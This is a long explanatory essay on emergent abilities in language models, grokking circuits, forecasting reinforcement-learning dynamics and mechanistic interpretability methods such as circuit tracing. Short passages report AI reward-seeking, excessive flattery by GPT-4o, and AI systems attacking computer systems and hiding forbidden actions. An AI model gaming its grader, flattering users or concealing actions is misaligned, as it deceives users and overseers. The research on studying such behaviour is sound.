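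| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

Accuracy on each digit rises steadily, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than sixfold. If we assume the historical sums had four-digit answers and work backwards, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. The per-digit rise looks much less like a sudden new ability, especially since the last model was more than 13 times the size of the one before. Small tests can also make a jump look sharper, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums.

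Berti and colleagues reply that partial credit can be a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 too low. This is a good reason not to call the model competent, but researchers can still use partial credit for forecasting. If accuracy per digit rises smoothly, they can extrapolate it and then work out how many whole answers the next model will get right. The harder problem is that researchers often find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Even a perfect forecast of accuracy per digit would not explain how the model adds.

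The objection also does not cover every case. Wei and colleagues found that a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, showed sharp jumps even when answers received partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found few signs of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, but they used a strict standard that required the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the median step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

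### Where the dispute stands

Work from 2025 and 2026, which Berti and colleagues review, suggests that both sides were partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on counting and addition, each from a different random start. Near the size at which the ability appears, some runs succeeded, others failed, and few fell in between. The proportion of successes rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size may therefore see either a jump or a gentle slope, depending on the random starts. In similar experiments with language models, the runs still split into two groups when the researchers used continuous scores.

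As with paresis, we can predict the proportion but not the individual case. Sun and Wang analysed two collections of public language models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found gradual curves on all twelve benchmarks. The split between runs can reconcile this result with sudden jumps, because an average over that many models can be smooth even if the ability appears abruptly in each of them.

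Some transitions appear in the loss itself, so a harsh scoring rule cannot have created them. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models learned almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, the models began to learn them. Gu and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity and that training allocates it wherever it reduces the loss most. From this they derive a threshold share proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α is the positive exponent in the scaling law for web text. Doubling the model's size should therefore more than halve the threshold.

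The overall loss is a less reliable guide to particular abilities. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that on some tasks all three stayed near chance until their loss fell below roughly the same value. But Elhady and colleagues found an exception. They trained two copies of one model further on Basque, adding 20% English text for one of them. The copies became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the copy trained with some English jumped by eight percentage points on a set of Basque questions. Tests showed that the other copy had quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

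### Grokking

The most detailed explanation of a sudden jump is for a much simpler task. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In one experiment, the network learned the given entries almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the missing ones. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking.

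In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues investigated what had changed inside such a network. Theirs learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had memorised the answers to these pairs by about 1,400 passes through them. It remained poor on the other pairs until about 9,400 passes, then improved rapidly and was almost perfect by 14,000.

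The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle, it does the following:

- It turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same with b.
- Its attention step and middle layer combine these into cos(2πk(a+b)/p) and sin(2πk(a+b)/p).
- Its output weights use them to give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

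When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the cosine is 1, its highest value. For example, with p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

With p = 113 and only one value of k, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, nearly as high as the correct answer's 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answers on either side of it score about −2. This explains why the network needs several circles, though nobody designed it to have them.

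A formula that matches a network's outputs might still misdescribe what happens inside it, so the researchers tested theirs with ablations, removing part of the computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's performance worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These ablations are interventions in Woodward's sense, and they show that the network's answers depend on the five frequencies.

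Nanda and colleagues then tested copies of the network saved during training. They removed the five frequencies from each copy and measured its error on the training pairs. After the network had memorised those pairs, this error began to rise, long before its answers to new pairs improved, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit while still appearing only to memorise. They also measured the error using only the five frequencies, and this began to fall before the jump. The circuit had grown gradually, and the sudden improvement came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

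These measures could not have predicted the jump in that first run, because the researchers needed the finished network to learn which frequencies to measure. Other runs produce networks that use different frequencies. Someone who expects the same kind of circuit in a new network could watch for a few frequencies growing stronger, but only because somebody had explained an earlier network.

### Later work on the circuit

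The explanation of why grokking happens has also led to predictions. Training in these experiments also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, a procedure called weight decay. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the circuit only when the training set exceeds a critical size. In the kind of test that Douglas asks for, they predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a much smaller set, and their experiments confirmed it.

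The account of the circuit also needed revision. Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that add by a different method, which they called the Pizza to distinguish it from the earlier Clock. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock. Doubling that angle gives 2, which is correct because 11 + 3 = 14. But the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so a Pizza network gets little information from any circle on which the two numbers are nearly opposite, and has to rely on its other circles. In a Clock network, the strength of the correct answer does not depend on how far apart the numbers are. Small changes to a network's design can determine which method it learns, and both kinds can answer every question correctly. The integral that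 Yip and colleagues found explains how a Pizza network doubles the angle.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the idea from addition to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects, by replacing rotations of a circle with more general matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used proofs to test two accounts, including this one. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, related to identifying a number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found therefore remains a good explanation of their network, but success at modular addition does not show that another network has the same circuit.

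Abramov and colleagues (reviewed in Berti et al.) produced grokking on questions that require several steps of reasoning about real-world facts, by adding more facts to the training data. This is some evidence that delayed jumps can occur in tasks more realistic than arithmetic, though the researchers did not identify a circuit as complete as the one for addition.

### Surprise and emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that researchers should not look for emergence in whether a performance curve jumps, since an ability can surprise people or appear abruptly without being emergent. Nobody would call it emergence when a program does nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop and then works perfectly.

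Krakauer and colleagues require a new coarse-grained description of the system. Engineers, for example, can describe a fluid by its density, pressure and flow without tracking any molecules. These variables "screen off" the molecular details, meaning that once the variables are known, the details add nothing essential to a prediction of the fluid's behavior. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to identify similar variables inside a language model, which would explain or predict an ability without reference to every weight and activation.

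They list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes abruptly into a new phase.
- The system itself uses compressed representations.
- It develops a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- What it learned for one task helps with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also require stronger evidence of emergence in systems that learn. The molecules in a fluid are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so the complex patterns they form are plainly not built in. Training a language model, however, adjusts every weight separately using an enormous amount of human text, and Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call an ability emergent if training had in effect programmed it. They consider a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board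 game Othello a promising but inconclusive example. It formed an internal representation of the board, but other researchers described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that it caused the network's choice of moves was weak.

The modular addition network shows several of these signs. Ten numbers, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, can replace the 512 activations in its middle layer with little loss of accuracy, and the circles are a new set of basic elements. The network was supposed to learn addition, but training did not specify the method, so the word "emergent" applies more naturally to the circles than to the ability to add.

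This view is nearly the reverse of epistemic emergence. For Hempel and Oppenheim, a property stops being emergent once a theory of the parts explains it. Krakauer and colleagues say that a claim of emergence "requires at minimum the identification of relevant coarse-grained variables". Read literally, this means that a property is emergent only once someone has found an explanation of it, or at least a compact basis for predicting it. The network's method of addition would then have become emergent in 2023, when researchers worked it out, although nothing in the network changed.

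On a better reading, emergence is a fact about the network that researchers can discover. An ability is emergent if a suitable coarse-grained description exists, whether or not anyone has found it, and researchers are justified in calling the ability emergent once they have found that description. But "explain or predict" is still too permissive, because a set of internal variables could predict an ability without producing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Berti and colleagues use a stricter test, which also requires that changing the proposed mechanism changes the behaviour. They note that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities in this way.

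Even on the better reading, the definition does not include unpredictability. An ability that rests on thousands of unrelated rules of thumb might surprise everyone and have no compact description. Krakauer and colleagues would not call it emergent, but it would be epistemically emergent for the people who failed to foresee it. This is a reason to separate the two ideas, since developers who want to predict what their next model will do need to worry about both kinds of ability.

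### What theory predicts about training

Some of the most active work on forecasting concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A language model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. It can also change traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes obey the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970:

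ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The second term is zero if the same answer always gets the same score. If 20% of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 1.1 times as likely, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share rises to 22%.

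To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that contained hints. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. When at least half of the hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change.

But the equation was bound to hold, apart from sampling error, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. The researchers also need the model from after the training step to calculate ω. The equation therefore explains how a trait spread, by showing that the trait accompanied the answers that training reinforced, but does not by itself predict that a trait will spread.

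A real forecast uses only what engineers know beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one based on population genetics. It predicts that a behaviour will become more or less common at a rate proportional to how common it already is and to its average advantage in reward. Applied to the reward itself, the theory predicts that reward rises in proportion to how much it varies among answers to the same prompt. The developers fitted the one unknown constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in 318 runs from measurements made before reinforcement learning began. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, which is high enough to be useful but leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

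Rare behaviours are harder to forecast because training can reinforce only what the model tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model chooses between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which it should switch to in some situations. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the model's original training data, nine out of ten runs with small groups of sampled answers learned to switch. When it was too rare, reinforcement learning cut its already low probability by between a quarter and a half. Whether a particular decision improved depended mainly on whether the run as a whole had begun to improve rapidly. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern near the threshold for a new ability, where some runs succeed and others fail.

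Once a training run is under way, its early steps can help predict the result. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-1 component of the change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Rank 1 means that multiplying one column of numbers by one row gives the whole table, so a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The component also changes almost linearly, so the researchers could extrapolate from a short early stretch of training to its end without understanding how the model reasons. They kept more than 96% of the final performance while training up to 2.5 times as fast.

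Other theories try to predict which strategies training will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation will favour strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, instead of just learning to do each task.

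*Physics of RL* shows in a toy model how this could happen. Skill at one task helps little with others, but reward-seeking, a habit of thinking about the grader, may help with all of them, so every added task strengthens it. In simulations, a model that started out less inclined to seek reward needed a greater variety of tasks before reward-seeking took over. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a reward-seeker, which *Physics of RL* describes as probably unrealistic.

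Evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during a run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared a model before and after more reinforcement learning, not varied training with uniform training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

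## What interpretability has explained in language models

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal variables and causal steps that produce it. Researchers could explain the modular addition network almost completely because it does only one thing. A language model uses the same weights to write poems, answer questions and do arithmetic, so researchers must first find out which parts matter for the output they want to explain.

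### What would count as an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

- It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not the software around it, which may pick words at random, search the web or combine several networks.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the network.
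- It is causal-mechanistic, so it traces the steps from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it writes out beforehand fails the first condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Varma and colleagues' account of grokking fails the second, because it relies on a hypothetical measure of circuit efficiency. The four conditions define a field of research, but an explanation can be valuable without meeting all of them. Varma and colleagues' account, for example, correctly predicted that networks would go back to memorising.

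Someone who used the Clock method to explain a Pizza network would predict its answers correctly but misdescribe how it reaches them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for explanatory faithfulness, meaning that an explanation's intermediate steps must closely match the network's activations. How close the match has to be depends on the explanation's purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than adjusting its behaviour slightly.

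### Finding the right parts

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that most research on explaining AI uses a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each tool answers one kind of question in one kind of situation. They give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the important parts of an image would point to the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network more systematically found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

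Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate several methods, as biologists do. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes the same three stages used in research on the body clock: decomposition, localisation (here, matching each part of a task to a part of the network) and recomposition.

Both works use the example of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the network's first five convolutional layers, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect, such as lines or colour contrasts. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that responded to curves. To check whether these neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves, and they responded whatever the colour or fill. One of the researchers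 then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same steps, and it responded to curves very much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it well enough to explain a small but general ability.

Language models are harder to decompose because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Each feature is a pattern of activation across many neurons. Different features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

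Rabiza argues that an analysis of a network's functions can count as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware. This is a reply to the objection a strict mechanist might raise, that a network is a mathematical object and has no physical parts. Such a sketch seems enough to explain why a model outputs one word and not another, since the same weights give essentially the same result on different chips.

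### Circuit tracing

The best-documented explanations of a commercial language model come from a method called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic. They applied it mainly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention steps move information from one token's position to another, and layers of neurons then process the information at each position. The method has five steps:

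1. **Build a more readable substitute.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the layers of neurons do, using features instead of neurons. Training penalises it for having many features active at once. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
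2. **Fit the substitute to one prompt.** They copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the substitute is inaccurate, so that its output matches the original's exactly.
3. **Calculate which features influence which.** They multiply each feature's activation by the strength of its connection to a later feature. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4. The result is a network of influences called an attribution graph.
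4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers keep those that matter most to the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand.
5. **Intervene in the original model.** Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

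*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

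The California swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step representing the state, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not explain why the swap produced "Sacramento". But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation. The researchers mainly explained one output, although swaps with other places show that the same step can lead to different answers.

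### Planning a rhyme

In another experiment, the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, even though it produces only one token at a time.

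Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers activated a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "green", even though that word did not rhyme. These interventions affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

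To test this more widely, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, a poem about moonlight that had originally continued with a "peaceful night" instead ended in "verdant green".

This explains in some detail why one line ended in "rabbit", and shows that similar features can control the last words of other rhyming lines, but it does not explain Haiku's general ability to write poetry. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may lack the right features for the others, or Haiku may not always choose a rhyme in advance.

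### Adding two-digit numbers

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough calculation with an exact one. One group of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another acts like a lookup table for the last digit, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a final 6. The features for the last digit of the answer weakened, while those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The explanation therefore predicts which part of the answer will change more reliably than what it will change to.

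For addition, researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most of the connections between these features fitted the same scheme. Features for an answer ending in 5, for instance, receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The scheme therefore explains a whole class of outputs, not just one sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark had described addition in language models as a kind of Clock method that works with several remainders at once. The two descriptions largely agree, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the Clock method.

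The feature for 6 + 9 also appeared in texts that contain no explicit sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence of a general ability than another sum would be, because the researchers had identified the feature on a different kind of text. But they have not explained what leads the model to add.

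When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of this procedure, so asking a model how it works is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation.

### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also tested an explanation across languages. They prompted Haiku in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the languages seemed to share, 20 were active on all three prompts. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features in each language with features from an English prompt for a synonym, and the model gave a synonym for "small" in the right language each time. When they instead replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, the model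 gave the opposite of "hot".

These tests go beyond explaining one output, because features found in English could be used to predict what would happen in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be made about six times as active as in the original synonym prompt, which put the model in an unusual state. The step from "opposite" to "large" also seems to work partly by changing the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

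### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples are successes, and they say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention patterns are the most important omission. Haiku correctly answered B, for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking the right option led to the answer, but not how the model identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

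The substitute also fails to reproduce everything the neurons do. The largest Haiku substitute had a reconstruction error of about 22% on a standardised measure. The corrections added in the second step make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. When the researchers asked Haiku for malicious software using words with scrambled spelling, the graph for those words consisted almost entirely of corrections. The researchers could see that the model refused, but could not trace the refusal back to the request.

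By default the graph shows only active features, but inactive ones can be just as important. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but has little information about the person, it may invent an answer. Explaining such an error requires finding out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Even the active features may be narrower than the parts we want in an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, which suggests that each feature represents something more specific than saying "during". An explanation of one prompt may therefore include features that play no role in the next, even if the model does much the same thing in both.

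They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. For pairs of features, they compared the influence in the graph with the effect that removing the first feature from the original model had on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which interventions to try. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later, because small differences between the substitute and the original accumulated.

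Circuit tracing clearly produces model-level, falsifiable explanations. It meets the causal-mechanistic condition only in part, because corrections and unexplained attention patterns leave gaps in the causal chain. It meets the ontic condition if the features are real parts of the original model. Swapping Texas for California is good evidence that some of them correspond to something real, but researchers have tested only a tiny proportion of the 30 million features this way.

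### Newer work

Researchers have since tried to make the method less laborious. Neuronpedia describes a joint effort by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, to repeat and extend the original work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features by reading their descriptions, instead of grouping them by hand. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97. Its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated measures of interpretability. The researchers then had it annotate 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and used another language model to choose which ones people should examine.

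The figure of 97 is not comparable with the much lower figure of a quarter. Patel and colleagues chose a task where they already knew what the intermediate step should be, whereas Lindsey and colleagues were trying to find out how the model handled many different prompts. Finding a group labelled "Texas" also does not show that changing the group would change the answer.

Another option is to study the model's own neurons instead of a substitute. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of learned features, according to *ADAG* (2026), which introduces a system for describing attribution graphs automatically. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that neurons' behavior can be described concisely and predicted. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado and, in rare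 cases, to tornadoes. They test such descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire.

This would remove one source of doubt, because a neuron is part of the model. Predicting new cases is also the right kind of test. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the term "fruitfulness" for an explanation's success on data that nobody had when it was proposed, and ranks it among the most important reasons for preferring one explanation to another. But a good description of a neuron explains only one part of the model, and researchers would still have to show how thousands of such parts produce an answer.

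A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether activating the feature will change what the model does. If this holds up, researchers could use the network's structure to choose which features to intervene on instead of testing them one by one.

Some observers are less impressed with the progress so far. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) review the field in *Unboxing the Black Box* and conclude that most studies address only fragments of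 the problem and do not add up to an understanding of a whole network.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

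An investigation of this kind needs a narrower explanation than the team's original goal required. To find out why a model tried to hide something on one occasion, investigators have to identify what that decision depended on, but they do not need to explain unrelated abilities such as writing poetry. They can test their answer by changing the relevant activations and running the same situation again. But a graph that shows nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is harmless, because Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method was quite likely to miss the part of a computation that matters for safety.

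## Arguments that large networks cannot be explained

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Better tools may raise that figure, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. But several critics believe that the difficulty lies in the networks themselves and that no tool will remove it.

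### Too much to summarise

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of the most advanced models into an account short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, about a billion times as much as a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short account were possible, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. A summary might cover typical cases, but it would lose the unusual ones, where the risks often lie.

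Rao (2025) turns part of this argument into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem is correct, but one input may not matter much. Suppose a network adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 and gets 1,000 of the 10,000 sums wrong, in no pattern. "It adds" describes 90% of its behaviour in two words. A complete account has to include the exceptions, and just identifying them takes about 4,700 bits in the most efficient code. But someone who wants to know why the network answers 95 to 36 + 59 does not need that list.

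Rao's theorem applies to explanations only because Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model's outputs and that people find interpretable. On this definition, even the Clock method would explain a Pizza network. The theorem therefore limits how well a simpler system can predict a network on every input, not how well anyone can say why the network gave a particular output.

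Rao also argues that local explanations, which cover only inputs close to a given one, can be much simpler than global ones. If we divide the range of each input into ten parts, a function of ten inputs has ten billion small regions, but an account of one region can be very short. However, Rao's account of a small region is that the output stays about the same throughout it, which predicts nearby outputs without explaining any of them. For larger regions, the proof doesn't count the space needed to store a separate output for each part.

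It is more useful to divide an explanation by question. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* suggests that a compressed description of a network should let people answer a question about one part by reading only a small portion of the description. Similarly, nobody can hold a whole encyclopedia in mind, but each article is short. The philosopher Carl Craver, who helped define mechanisms, takes a similar view of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate reasons to leave details out.

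Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it mainly concerns prediction. After a model does something dangerous, investigators can ask what that one output depended on, and the answer may be short. A short general account of the model would not have told them in advance which strange input would cause the problem. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to pessimists that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. This is a fair reply to general pessimism about complexity, but having all the weights does not make an explanation shorter. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not yet produced a clear success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people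 noticed from its behaviour and, as far as is publicly known, fixed it without finding a circuit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks. They point out that meteorologists study large-scale patterns instead of tracing every molecule, and they recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This is closer to mechanistic explanation than they suggest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that biology has mechanisms at many levels, and that a mechanistic approach need not treat the lowest as the most important. A researcher who suppresses a pattern and sees the network's behaviour change has learned part of what that behaviour depends on.

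The compression argument is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that one short account could explain everything a language model does, but it gives little reason to think that any particular behaviour has no explanation.

### Abilities that rules cannot capture

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that human-readable rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that if such rules could fully explain a model, describing its behaviour on every input, they would amount to an expert system. Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s, and engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. Cheng infers that no set of rules can fully explain a language model, because expert systems are much weaker than language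 models.

The history of expert systems shows only how much engineers could learn by interviewing experts, so it doesn't establish a limit on what other sets of rules could do. A trained network is already a set of simple arithmetical rules, one for each unit. Anyone can read each rule, and together they are exactly as capable as the network. If "human-readable" instead means that a person can take in the whole set at once, Cheng needs to show that no set that small could match a language model, which is the compression argument again.

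The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If no readable set of rules covers everything a model can do, then any such set leaves out some of its abilities, but these need not be the valuable ones. For example, addition is useful, and researchers can explain a good deal of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

Cheng's second argument does not depend on the number of rules. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The cook's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and these variables also affect one another. Cheng argues that language, logic and mathematical formulas are all discrete, so they can never fully capture variables that are continuously coupled in this way. But the ring of three genes is also continuously coupled, and three equations are enough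 to explain why it oscillates.

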